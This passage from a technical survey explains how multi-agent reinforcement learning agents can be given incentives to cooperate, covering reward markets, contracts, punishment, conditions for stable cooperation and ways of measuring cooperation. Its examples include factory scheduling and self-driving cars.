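4. The market function transfers reward between the trading agents and settles debts from earlier trades, which it records on a balance sheet.
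5. Each agent updates its policy using its adjusted reward.

The learning rule does not change. By default, an agent pays a debt only once it has earned a positive reward. According to Schmid's thesis, early experiments without a debt limit made learning very unstable. The thesis also cites earlier work in which programs rewarded each other with newly created money in endless loops. In the thesis, agents can pass on only reward they have earned, and each new episode cancels unpaid debts.

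### Buying an action or a share

In the action market, an agent names an action it wants from another agent and pays a fixed price if the other takes that action in the same step. In Refinery, where a unit of raw material is worth 0.02 to the refiner and 5 to a consumer once refined, a trade at an illustrative price of 1 might go like this:

1. The consumer names "refine" as the action it wants from the refiner.
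2. The refiner refines a unit in the same step, so the consumer owes it 1.
3. The consumer has not earned anything yet, so the debt goes on the balance sheet.
4. Some steps later, the consumer uses the refined unit, earns 5 and pays the refiner 1.

The consumer ends up with 4 instead of 0, and the refiner with 1 instead of 0.02. The refiner takes a risk, because the debt lapses if the episode ends before the consumer earns anything.

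In the shareholder market, an agent acquires a fixed share of another agent's future reward, called a dividend. Suppose the dividend is 10 per cent, and the refiner asks for a share in the consumer at a step when the consumer is willing to sell one. From then on, each refined unit the consumer uses brings the refiner 0.5 and leaves the consumer 4.5. Any dividend above 0.4 per cent makes refining worth more than 0.02. The consumer may even give the share away, because it gains when the refiner has a stake in its success.

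A share does not oblige its holder to do anything. The refiner could hold one and still consume the raw material, but it would then receive no dividend on that unit. The effect resembles social value orientation, except that the shareholder receives part of the other agent's actual reward. In Smartfactory, a low-priority agent would stand aside if it held more than a fifth of the high-priority agent's reward.

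### Results with 2 to 16 agents

In the Conflict game, the two-player game with adjustable conflict, a market kept the learners' combined reward at or near the maximum at every level of conflict. According to Schmid's thesis, the reward fell short only around α = 1.5, where a mismatch starts to give a higher total reward than a match.

The payoffs suggest a reason. A mismatch lowers player 1's payoff by 0.375 and raises player 2's by 2α − 2.625. At α = 3, player 2 gains 3.375, so any price between 0.375 and 3.375 benefits both players. At α = 1.6, player 2 gains only 0.575, so the price has to fall between 0.375 and 0.575. The designer sets one price in advance and could easily miss such a narrow range.

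In the two simulated factories, one of the two markets gave the highest combined reward in every setting that Schmid and colleagues tested, from 4 agents to 16. In their charts, which cover 8 and 16 agents and average 20 runs, deep Q-learners did better than PPO learners with both markets. PPO did noticeably worse with the action market than with the shareholder market.

The researchers suspect that PPO had trouble with the larger number of choices. The table applies their formulas to agents with four ordinary actions, such as moving in four directions. In the last column, an agent can make a separate offer to every other agent at once, which the experiments did not allow.

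| Agents | Shareholder market | Action market, one offer at a time | Action market, offers to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 32 | 52 | 500 |
| 8 | 64 | 116 | 312,500 |
| 16 | 128 | 244 | 122 billion |

Higher prices and dividends also gave agents with low-priority jobs a larger share of the total reward. In the shareholder market, higher dividends lowered the total, perhaps because an agent that gives away much of its reward has less reason to finish its own job. The price mattered less in the action market. At every price tested, both markets were more efficient than having no market.

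The same research group later applied trading to computer scheduling. In *Decentralized scheduling through an adaptive, trading-based multi-agent system* (Kölle, Rietdorf and Schmid, 2022), agents successfully learned to trade the right to use processor cores. This is close to customers trading machine time, though it is also a simulation.

### A negative price in the prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, only a negative price helped. A negative price reverses the payment, so an agent that names an action is paid if the other agent takes it. At a price of −1.9, an agent that names defection therefore fines its partner 1.9 for defecting. Schmid and colleagues found that learners at this price consistently switched to mutual cooperation after about 500 rounds.

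A version of the game from *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) shows the effect clearly. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| Actions | Original payoffs | With a fine of 1.9 for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Player 1 cooperates, player 2 defects | −3, 0 | −1.1, −1.9 |
| Player 1 defects, player 2 cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.9, −1.1 |
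| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Defecting gains a player 1 without the fine and loses 0.9 with the fine of 1.9, whatever the other player does. The fine has to exceed both T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and P − S, the gain from defecting against a defector, which are both 1 here. In the version from the first section, T − R is 2, so a fine of 1.9 would be slightly too small, and exploiting a cooperator would still earn 3.1, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

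A positive price of 1.9 for cooperating would produce exactly the same table if both agents always offered it. But while its partner cooperates, an agent saves 1.9 per round by withdrawing its offer, and if both withdraw, they are back in the original dilemma. Penalizing defection costs an agent nothing when its partner cooperates and earns it 1.9 when the partner defects.

However, the agents can also name cooperation as the action to be fined. If its partner always cooperates, an agent can collect 1.9 every round this way, and the fine gives the partner a reason to defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium of the single-round game once agents also choose which action to name. The learners may have kept cooperating partly because they had stopped trying alternatives. In the thesis's Conflict game runs, exploration fell almost to zero over the first 500 rounds, about as long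 as the prisoner's dilemma learners took to settle. That timing would fit this explanation if both experiments used the same exploration schedule.

Agents also seem to have withdrawn positive offers in the 2018 experiments. In a coin game with the same rewards and penalties as Unfair Coins, each agent could pay the other 1.25 to step back from a coin. The number of trades rose sharply over the first 200 episodes and then slowly declined. Schmid and colleagues suggest that agents stopped making offers because the other might step back without being paid. Both agents still earned more than they did without trading.

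### Gifts and learned incentives

Gifting, which Lupu and Precup introduced in 2020, lets an agent give reward to another without asking for anything in return. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two versions: the giver either loses the reward it gives or draws on a fixed budget for each episode, in which case the gift adds to the group's total reward. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent divides its reward between itself and the others according to learned weights, which leaves the group's total unchanged.

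Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria. In a single round, a gift that comes out of the giver's reward is a loss, so a self-interested agent would not make one. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) points out that in repeated play, however, one agent's policy can depend on receiving a gift. Gifts can also help during training. In a stag hunt, for example, a gift can reduce a partner's risk and encourage it to try hunting the stag.

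Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, explain why agents have trouble learning to pay each other by trial and error. A payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after many updates, often over several episodes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. In one of their games, an agent can earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1 for doing so. A payment of 2 would leave the first agent with 8 and the second with 1, but the first may never connect the payment with the open door.

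Their solution gives each agent a second network, separate from its policy, that decides how much to pay the others for their actions. The recipients first update their policies using the payments. The payer then observes how they behave and adjusts its payments in this direction:

∇_η J = Σ_j (∇_η θ̂_j)ᵀ · ∇_θ̂_j J

Here η stands for the weights of the payment network, θ̂_j for the weights of recipient j's updated policy, and J for the payer's own reward from the environment. The first factor measures how a change in the payments would have changed the recipient's update. The second measures how that change in the recipient's policy would affect the payer's reward. In the full method, the payer also subtracts a cost for the payments.

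Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents learn mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the payer has to observe the others' actions and model how they learn, which a competitor might not reveal. The cost of the payments also affects only the payment network, not the reward that trains the payer's policy. Schmid's thesis avoids creating new reward because doing so would be hard to justify in real applications.

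### A manager for the supply chain

The manager in the supply-chain simulation by Akatsuka and colleagues offers each factory an incentive for every part it orders from each supplier. The manager's goal is to maximise the factories' total reward minus what it pays them.

Excluding payments, the factories' average score rose by 0.112. The payments added only about 0.008. The manager may have mostly changed decisions that were already close, since moving an order can be worthwhile without a payment if it secures the shared bonus.

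However, the manager receives 531 numbers, covering everything the three factories observe and their latest orders, and competing firms might refuse to share that much. The scheme also needs an organisation that profits when the factories do, so that it can afford the incentives. Akatsuka and colleagues warn that cleverer agents might exploit the manager. Such agents could presumably order from the cheap supplier until the manager pays them to stop.

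The manager learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, found that this works poorly for a central incentive designer even in small games. Their designer instead calculates how its incentives change the agents' learning, as the payers in the 2020 method do.

### Contracts that agents sign in advance

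A contract prevents agents from withdrawing their offers. Christoffersen and colleagues propose a scheme in which one agent suggests a rule for transferring reward. The transfers can depend on the state and on everyone's actions, and the rule takes effect only if every agent accepts it. The agents can then still act as they like, but the transfers happen automatically.

In one prisoner's dilemma, a contract makes a defector pay the other player 1.5. Each player then does better by cooperating, and expects a payoff of −1 instead of the −2 that would follow if either refused to sign. Neither player can later drop the fine for defecting or start fining cooperation, as players can in the action market.

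Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward if everyone observes the full state and the proposer has a wide enough choice of contracts. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if, starting from any state, no agent could gain by changing only its own policy, which rules out empty threats.

The proof also shows that contracts can be unfair, because the proposer can offer the others just what they would get without a contract and keep all the gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could demand a payment of 1 for signing, which would leave the proposer with 0 and the other player with −2. A designer can limit the transfers to protect the other agents, but this may lower the total payoff. Letting several agents propose contracts can also lead to worse outcomes.

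In the driving example, an ambulance approaches a merge behind slower cars. The ambulance loses 100 at every step until it gets past, while each car loses only 1 per step for its own delay. The ambulance proposes a rate of payment. When it reaches the merge, it pays each car behind it that rate multiplied by the car's distance behind. Any car still ahead pays the ambulance the same rate multiplied by the car's distance ahead.

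With two, four or eight vehicles, contracts gave a much higher total reward than separate training and about the same as a central controller. But the simulation already had controllers that prevented collisions and managed the merging, so the agents controlled only their acceleration. The researchers designed the form of the contract by hand, and the ambulance chose only a single number. A real ambulance usually has a legal right of way and should not have to pay for it.

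### Punishment that costs both sides

A fine transfers reward from one agent to another, but a punishment can leave both worse off. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the punisher loses up to c and the punished agent loses up to δ. The group therefore benefits only if the threat of punishment deters enough defection to outweigh these losses.

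They tested this in a game where five agents each decide whether to put 1 into a common pool. The pool triples and all five share it equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of its own 1 and loses 0.4. If the other four each impose a penalty of δ on an agent that doesn't contribute, contributing becomes worthwhile when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. In simulations, all agents learned to contribute when δ was at least 0.3, at every cost c tested. At δ = 0.2, they did so only when c was 0.4 or less.

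Each agent detects defection by training a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. The agent punishes worse defections more heavily, and punishes less often if earlier punishments did not reduce defection. In the coin game, agents with a trained detector earned a total of 24.6, compared with 0.01 for agents with an untrained one. Adjusting how often to punish made almost no difference there, because agents that trained together learned to avoid punishment. It mattered more against opponents that never changed their behaviour.

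The detector treats harm to the punisher as defection, which isn't always right. In the give-way game, a car earns less when the other goes first, even if the other has the right of way. A car with this detector might punish a driver for following the rules.

Tang and colleagues also tested a penalty method that Schmid and others had developed from the market idea. This method rewards agents for punishing. In several games, its agents neglected their tasks to pursue this reward and did worse than ordinary independent learners. Agents in the negative-price market have a similar incentive because they profit from fines.

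The mechanisms differ in who pays, who decides and what somebody has to observe:

| Mechanism | Who pays | Who decides | What somebody must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action market | The agent that names the action, if the price is positive | Buyer and seller, at each step | Whether the seller took the action |
| Shareholder market | The agent that issued the share | Both agents, when they trade | The issuer's reward |
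| Gifting | The giver, unless it has a free budget | The giver | The gift |
| Learned incentives | The giver, through a separate cost | The giver | Others' actions and how they learn |
| Supply-chain manager | The manager | The manager | All the factories' observations and orders |
| Formal contract | Whichever agent the contract specifies | One proposer, with everyone's consent | The state and often everyone's actions |
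| Adaptive punishment | Punisher and punished | The punisher | The actions of agents in view |

### Trading in a factory

These markets need a trusted party to enforce the trades. In the simulations, the environment does this, so no agent can cheat. A factory operator could do the same, because its software already controls the machines and it bills the customers. But customers may not trust an operator that has its own jobs in the plant or earns a fee on every trade.

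Simulated agents exchange reward one for one, as if it were worth the same to everyone. Factory customers can use money instead, and many can estimate what a late delivery would cost them, but an engineer then has to express each agent's reward in money too. Payments also discourage customers from calling every job urgent, since a customer would not pay more to go first than they would lose by waiting. However, a customer with an urgent job and little cash could lose the machine to a richer customer whose job matters less.

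Machine records make it easy to verify which job ran on a machine and when, but they may not show whether a refiner did its work well. A buyer of refined material would do better to pay for a unit that has passed inspection than for the act of refining.

Paying agents to stand aside may encourage them to get in the way, since an agent could approach a machine it doesn't need just to collect the payment. The operator can prevent this by first allocating time slots and letting agents sell only the slots they hold, much as Kölle and colleagues' agents trade the right to use processor cores. This also limits the number of possible offers, because an agent offers a slot for sale instead of bidding for every action of every other agent.

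Even an honest trade can harm a third customer, for example if a longer job moves into an earlier slot and delays the job after it. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary trades are improvements only if they harm no one outside the trade. The operator could require the traders to compensate anyone they delay.

### Trading between cars

Two cars at a merge have no common operator and only a few seconds to agree. The companies operating them would have to choose a trusted party in advance and give it a reliable way to identify each car. The scheme would not cover most human drivers.

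Companies could settle these payments later, rather than at each merge. Suppose, as in the previous section, that a car loses 2 seconds by making room and saves the merging car 5, and that two companies agree on a payment worth 3.5 seconds each time. If the first company's cars make room for the second's 1,000 times in a month, and the second's make room for the first's 900 times, the second company owes the value of 350 seconds. But each car's reward has to include the payment during training, or the car will have no incentive to make room.

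A standing agreement like this would also avoid the problem of too many offers, because cars would not have to negotiate on the road. The action market would work poorly in brief encounters, because the buyer makes its offer in the same step as the seller acts, so the seller can't see the offer before deciding. Agents can learn what to expect from each other by training together, but not in a single encounter between strangers.

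Money raises harder questions on the road than in a factory, because passengers value their time differently and wealthier ones could buy priority at every junction. Shares would give each company a stake in its competitor's success, which might weaken competition between them. Schmid notes that competitors can also cooperate in unwelcome ways, such as forming cartels and fixing prices.

It is also hard to verify that a car made room. Its records may show that it slowed down, but not whether it did so for the merging car or for a lorry ahead. The ambulance contract avoids this problem by basing payments on the vehicles' positions, which sensors can measure, but it also pays cars that would have been behind the ambulance anyway.

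Companies would have to collect any fines afterwards, because a car that punished another by braking or blocking its path would endanger both. They would also need to agree on who was at fault. A road authority could avoid some of this negotiation by setting the payments itself, and Yang, Wang and colleagues list traffic tolls among the possible long-term uses of their method. Unlike a private agreement between two fleets, a toll can cover human drivers.

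## Conditions under which cooperation lasts

Two companies whose cars make room for each other in return for payment may stop if the payments end, if a fault makes one fleet look selfish, or if a third company's cars join the road. Each of these events tests a different kind of stability. Cooperation can be stable in the sense that:

1. no agent gains by deviating from it, which is the definition of an equilibrium;
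2. learning returns to it after a disturbance, such as an accidental defection;
3. it survives the arrival of newcomers with other policies.

Two agents who play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can sustain cooperation with grim trigger, a strategy in which each cooperates until either one defects and then defects forever. If both care enough about future rewards, this is an equilibrium because neither gains by defecting. But a single accidental defection ends their cooperation permanently.

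Pavlov, which switches actions only after a low reward, recovers from the same accident. In the next round, the agent that defected defects again, the other switches to defecting, and both earn only 1, so both go back to cooperating. However, against a newcomer that always defects, Pavlov cooperates every second round. It averages 0.5 per round, while the newcomer averages 3, the same as each agent earns when both cooperate.

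Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, also study recovery, but for a whole group, as its ability to maintain its collective well-being through a disruption. They scored recorded runs of a small apple-harvesting game by how well the group maintained its well-being, then learned a reward function that gives the better runs a higher total. Combining this reward with the agents' individual rewards made the group less likely to use up its apples. The result is about how a trained group copes with a shock, so it does not show that agents that have learned to defect would learn to cooperate again.

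### Punishing defection for ever

Grim trigger is an equilibrium only if the agents give enough weight to the future. Against a partner who follows it, an agent can expect:

cooperating for ever: R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ)

defecting now: T + γP + γ²P + … = T + γP/(1 − γ)

Cooperating is at least as good if R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and rearranging gives:

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

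With the payoffs from the first section, the minimum γ for cooperation to last is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. A defector gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round. At γ = 1/2, the later losses are worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which adds up to 2, the same as the gain. The threat of permanent defection is also believable, because once both agents defect, neither gains by cooperating alone.

Cooperation lasts only if the agents don't know which round is the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round, so neither could threaten to punish a defection in the round before. The same reasoning would lead them to defect in every earlier round. It doesn't apply when the end is uncertain. If the agents value later rewards as much as present ones, the discount factor γ is the probability that there will be another round.

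Shorter punishments let agents resume cooperation after a mistake but require more patient agents. If both agents defect for k rounds after a defection and then cooperate again, the condition for cooperation to last with these payoffs is γ + γ² + … + γᵏ ≥ 1.

| Rounds of punishment | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 (as in Pavlov) | None below 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
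| For ever | 0.50 |

*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general condition for Pavlov as γ > (T − R)/(R − P). If the temptation payoff T were 4 instead of 5, a discount factor γ above 1/2 would be enough.

### Strangers, fleets and factory agents

In the earlier merge example, a car loses 2 seconds by making room and saves the other car 5. Suppose two drivers keep meeting and each is equally likely to be the one who needs to merge. If both are courteous, each saves an average of 1.5 seconds per encounter. If one refusal ends the courtesy for ever, making room is worthwhile when 2 ≤ 1.5γ/(1 − γ), so γ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. Two strangers on a motorway have almost no chance of meeting again, so the threat of losing future favours gives them no reason to make room.

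Company fleets are in a better position to sustain cooperation. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) cites research on people in which being identifiable promoted cooperation and sanctions helped sustain it. A robotaxi usually carries its company's name, and the company remains the same player even if the two cars never meet again. If each company reviewed the other's behaviour once a day, a round would last one day, and even a company that halved the value of a reward for each year of delay would have a discount factor of 0.998 per round.

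However, the discount factor used in training applies to much shorter steps. At γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a reward one minute away counts 0.24 per cent as much as an immediate one. A car trained this way can't learn to be courteous today for the sake of tomorrow's merges, so the company would have to decide whether its whole fleet should be courteous.

Fleets would also need to tolerate mistakes. Suppose they meet 1,000 times a day and each encounter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being mistaken for a refusal. The chance of a day without a false alarm is about 37 per cent, so permanent punishment would probably end cooperation within days. Companies could instead respond to the rate of refusals over a month, and retaliate by withholding courtesy rather than driving dangerously.

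Agents that share a factory meet often, and the machines record who took which slot. In the Smartfactory example where each agent has the urgent job half the time, an agent that refuses to give way gains 1 in that encounter. If the other agent then stops giving way too, the first loses an average of 1 in every later encounter. For cooperation to last, the discount factor γ from one encounter to the next must therefore again be at least 1/2. With 50 steps between encounters, a discount factor of 0.99 per step gives a γ of 0.61, which is high enough, while 0.95 gives 0.08, which is too low. As before, patience makes no difference to a customer who never has the urgent job.

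### Why learners can miss the equilibrium

A learner without memory can't punish defection, because it can't tell a round that follows a defection from any other. Patience therefore doesn't help it cooperate.

Memory makes punishment possible but doesn't ensure that agents will learn it. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* identifies three policies on which two copies of a Q-learner that remembers one round can settle: always defecting, grim trigger and Pavlov. Always defecting is an equilibrium at any discount factor, and the other two are equilibria if the agents are patient enough. Whether the agents cooperate therefore depends on the course of learning.

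Early learning favours defection because the partner is still acting at random. Its next move doesn't depend on what the agent has just done, so defecting doesn't reduce the agent's later rewards. Grim trigger is particularly hard to discover by trial and error, since one exploratory defection ends the cooperation whose value the agents are trying to learn.

The proof that Q-learners can escape mutual defection relies on optimistic starting values. With T = 4, γ = 0.6 and the other payoffs unchanged, permanent mutual defection is worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. If the agents start with an estimate between 2.5 and about 4.4 for cooperating after mutual defection, their estimate for defecting falls towards 2.5 as they keep defecting. Once it drops below the estimate for cooperating, they try cooperating. Both copies use the same table of estimates, so they switch together. With suitable starting values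 for the other entries, they go on to learn Pavlov. Agents from two companies have separate tables and might not switch at the same moment.

### Self-interested cars that sort themselves into lanes

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent cooperates only because defecting would leave it worse off later. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, study traffic in which cars may cooperate without the threat of later losses. They use the term "collective rationality" for cooperation that emerges among agents that each pursue their own interests.

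They simulated a three-lane ring road one kilometre long, at four traffic densities and with self-driving cars making up 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the traffic. In each of these 12 scenarios, the self-driving cars learned when to change lanes by deep Q-learning. At each step, a car received:

reward = w₁·(own speed) − w₂·(1 if it changes lanes, otherwise 0)

Fixed rules controlled the human-driven cars and the distance every car kept from the one ahead. For comparison, the researchers ran the same traffic with rules controlling the self-driving cars' lane changes.

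The learning cars changed lanes less often than the rule-based ones. In a typical run, they formed groups in the left and middle lanes, while more of the human-driven cars moved to the right. Grouping saves space because a self-driving car in the simulation follows as little as 1 second behind another self-driving car, but stays at least 1.25 seconds behind a human-driven one. Human-driven cars always leave at least 1.5 seconds. The highest traffic flow rose by 90 to 130 vehicles per lane per hour.

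The outcome was only approximately better for everyone. Chen and colleagues accept a scenario if neither type of car is more than 4 per cent slower on average than in the comparison, and all 12 scenarios meet this standard. The human-driven cars were never more than 1 per cent slower on average, so the larger losses fell on the self-driving cars. The researchers estimate that human drivers received 65 per cent of the benefit.

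The evidence that the cars reached an equilibrium is also weak. The study counts traffic as in equilibrium once speeds and gaps stay nearly constant for 20 seconds, but traffic can be that steady even when a car could gain by changing its policy.

The result depends on several conditions:

- Self-driving cars can follow each other more closely than they follow human drivers.
- The road is not fully congested.
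- All the self-driving cars belong to one company and share a network.
- The road has no exits, so no car has to leave its group to turn off.

The penalty for changing lanes also matters because it keeps the reward from being purely selfish. Chen and colleagues included it partly because lane changes disturb surrounding traffic.

These findings are consistent with the earlier ones on greedy learning because the game is different. *Evidence and quantification of cooperation of driving agents in mixed traffic flow* (2024) describes the underlying model, in which two types of vehicle bargain over the width of the road. Suppose the self-driving cars need 40 per cent of the width to go as fast as they would in mixed traffic, and the human-driven cars need 50 per cent. If the two types separate, they can use the remaining 10 per cent to go faster. The model has several equilibria, and some of the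 separated ones are on the Pareto frontier. If the two types together needed more than the full width, mixed traffic would be the only equilibrium.

Self-interest can therefore keep the cars in a good arrangement once they find one, whereas it always favours defection in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The lane game is more like the earlier example of four jobs on two machines, which had both a good and a bad equilibrium.

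The two groups still have to divide the spare width. Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Sharing the Road*, had two language-model agents, one for each type of vehicle, bargain over the road. The agents agreed in 32 per cent of trials when both were told to claim as much as possible, and in 99 per cent when both were told to be fair, though in the fair trials they often left some of the road unclaimed. The study did not test whether the agreements were equilibria.

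### After the incentives stop

Whether cooperation outlasts the incentives that produced it also depends on the game. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) added a planning agent to three social dilemmas. The planner watched two learners and could raise or lower each one's reward by up to 3. After 4,000 rounds, the researchers switched it off and let the learners continue for another 4,000. The table shows the probability that both cooperated, averaged over ten runs.

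| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never any incentives | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| After 4,000 rounds with incentives | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After 4,000 more rounds without them | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Without the incentives, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the stag hunt. With the payoffs in this experiment, a learner does better by cooperating if its partner cooperates more than half the time. Both learners started out cooperating 25 per cent of the time and would have drifted towards defection without the planner. Once the planner had moved them past 50 per cent, they needed no more help to keep cooperating.

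In this version of chicken, a learner gains by defecting when its partner cooperates more than two-thirds of the time, so mutual cooperation gradually breaks down. The runs varied widely, and some may still have been changing when the experiment ended. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation collapsed because the learners had no memory of earlier rounds and could not replace the planner's penalties with their own.

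Permanent incentives can be applied less often over time. As cooperation became common, the planner learned to punish defection instead of rewarding cooperation, and there was less and less defection to punish. A factory operator might need to keep a fine that it rarely collects. Temporary incentives would suit problems like the stag hunt, such as getting drivers to adopt a new convention that everyone will want to follow once most others do.

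### When the rewards change

Even permanent incentives can fail if their size no longer suits the rewards. One example is mutual acknowledgment token exchange (MATE), which Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) describe in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its neighbours a token, which adds a fixed amount x to their rewards. Each neighbour then checks whether, with the token included, it is also doing well enough. If so, it sends x back, and if not, it sends −x, which penalises the first agent.

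In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators each receive R + 2x, where x is the token. If one agent exploits the other, the exploiter receives T − x and the cooperator receives S + x. Cooperating is the better choice whatever the other agent does, provided that x is at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. With the payoffs from the first section, a token of 1 is just enough. If every payoff were ten times as large, a token of 1 would be too small, because exploiting a cooperator would earn 49 and cooperating with one would earn 32. *MEDIATE* (2024), which extends the method, calls the preset token its central limitation. *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026) proposes a token that adapts during training.

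Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, replace the token with differences in reward. With two agents, their method, DRIVE, works like this:

1. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its current reward to the other.
2. The other agent subtracts that number from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference.
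3. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the other subtracts it.

Suppose one agent has exploited the other for so long that the victim's average is close to 0. The exploiter sends 5 and receives −5, so it ends up with 0 and the victim with 5. This swaps the temptation and sucker's payoffs, which makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does. Cooperation is still the better choice if all the payoffs are multiplied by ten.

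The full swap happens only after repeated exploitation. If the victim had been earning 3 per round, a first defection brings a penalty of about 2. This leaves the exploiter with about 3, roughly what it would have earned by cooperating. The penalty grows as the victim's average earnings fall.

Altmann and colleagues trained groups of 2 to 12 agents 20 times in each of four games, while the rewards grew steadily, jumped in steps, shrank or oscillated. DRIVE maintained cooperation except for brief dips when the oscillating rewards came close to zero. MATE, with its token fixed at 1, did about as well when rewards stayed the same, but it withstood only one type of change in one game. It failed even when rewards shrank and a token of 1 was more than large enough, perhaps because the token was so large that the ordinary rewards had little effect.

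The proof for DRIVE covers only changes that multiply every agent's reward by the same positive number or add the same amount to it. It shows that the incentive to cooperate remains under these changes, but doesn't show that learning will converge. In a factory, one customer's jobs might become more valuable while another's did not, which the proof doesn't cover. An agent that earned 5 for an urgent job could then receive a reply of −4 from a neighbour that averages 1, even if it had taken nothing from that neighbour.

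DRIVE also relies on honest reports. An agent that understates its average increases the other's penalty, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation. Competing companies would need a way to verify each other's reports.

### What convergence guarantees

Cooperation can't last if the agents' policies never settle. In the section on congestion, drivers who changed routes one at a time were certain to settle because each switch lowered the potential. Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, give conditions under which cars with separate objectives have a similar potential. Each car's reward must have this form:

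r_i = α_i·own_i + Σ_j β_ij·pair_ij

The term own_i depends only on car i's state and action. It could measure, for example, how far the car is from its preferred speed. The term pair_ij depends on cars i and j and must have the same value for both, as a shared penalty for nearly colliding would. A car's next position and speed must also depend only on its own action, which is reasonable as long as cars don't collide.

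The potential is then the weighted sum of all the own terms and all the pair terms, with each pair counted once. When one car changes its policy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that car's long-run reward. Yan and Liu combine this with an existing theorem that the cars' policies converge to a Nash equilibrium if every car repeatedly takes a suitably small step in the direction that raises its own reward. The theorem assumes that each car has its own policy, with a separate probability for every action in every state, and that every state can occur.

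The result as stated allows two cars to weight their shared pair term differently. The potential would then match only one car's gain, so the proof works only if β_ij = β_ji or if rescaling a car's whole reward makes the weights equal.

Convergence does not guarantee a good outcome. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, meets all the conditions. Its usual payoffs are the sum of an own term, which is 5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, and a pair term, which is 3 if both cooperate, −4 if both defect and 0 otherwise.

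| Outcome | Potential | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| One defects | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 6 | 2 |

Learners that climb this potential converge to mutual defection, which has the lowest total reward. The two columns differ because the total reward counts each pair term twice, once for each agent, while the potential counts it once. The give-way game also has a potential, but it is equally high whichever car goes first, so convergence doesn't determine which car has priority.

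In their experiments, Yan and Liu trained one network for all the cars directly on the potential. This is closer to training a team than to separate companies each learning from their own reward, and the theorem does not cover it. They tested the network in 500 scenarios of a car merging into a lane of traffic and averaged the results over five training runs.

| Other cars | Collisions in 500 scenarios | Merging car's average speed |
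|---|---|---|
| Same trained policy | 0 | 11.0 m/s |
| Rule-based drivers | 0 | 5.7 m/s |
| Constant speed, no reaction | 15.4 | 1.8 m/s |

The merging car had no collisions with newcomers that followed simple rules, but travelled at about half the speed. A car that had learned alone among rule-based drivers also had no collisions with these newcomers, and averaged 9.7 m/s. The car that had learned alone had 15.6 collisions with cars that didn't react, so training alongside other learners gave almost no extra protection against drivers who never give way.

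## How cooperation is measured

Yan and Liu's merging car had no collisions among either copies of itself or rule-based drivers, but it travelled half as fast among the rule-based drivers. A collision count alone would not show this difference. When the agents also have different goals, no single score can measure how well they cooperate.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), total reward was about the same early and late in training, although the agents had gone from peace to constant conflict. The agents harvest apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and they can fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps. At first they mostly left each other alone. They then learned to harvest so fast that the apples ran out, and their total reward fell to less than half its starting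 level. It later recovered to slightly above the starting level because the agents had begun shooting one another, so fewer of them were harvesting at any time.

### Total reward, equality and the worst-off agent

If R_i is agent i's reward over an episode and N is the number of agents, three common measures are:

total reward = Σ_i R_i

worst-off agent's reward = min_i R_i

equality = 1 − Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j| / (2N · Σ_i R_i)

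The equality index that Perolat and colleagues use is one minus the Gini coefficient, so it is 1 when all agents earn the same. They also measure sustainability, the average time at which agents collect their rewards, and peace, the average number of agents still in play.

A fourth measure is the distance from the Pareto frontier. One way to define it is the largest amount by which every agent's reward could rise at once. This amount is zero on the frontier.

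Suppose four cars share a junction and an engineer can choose between three policies:

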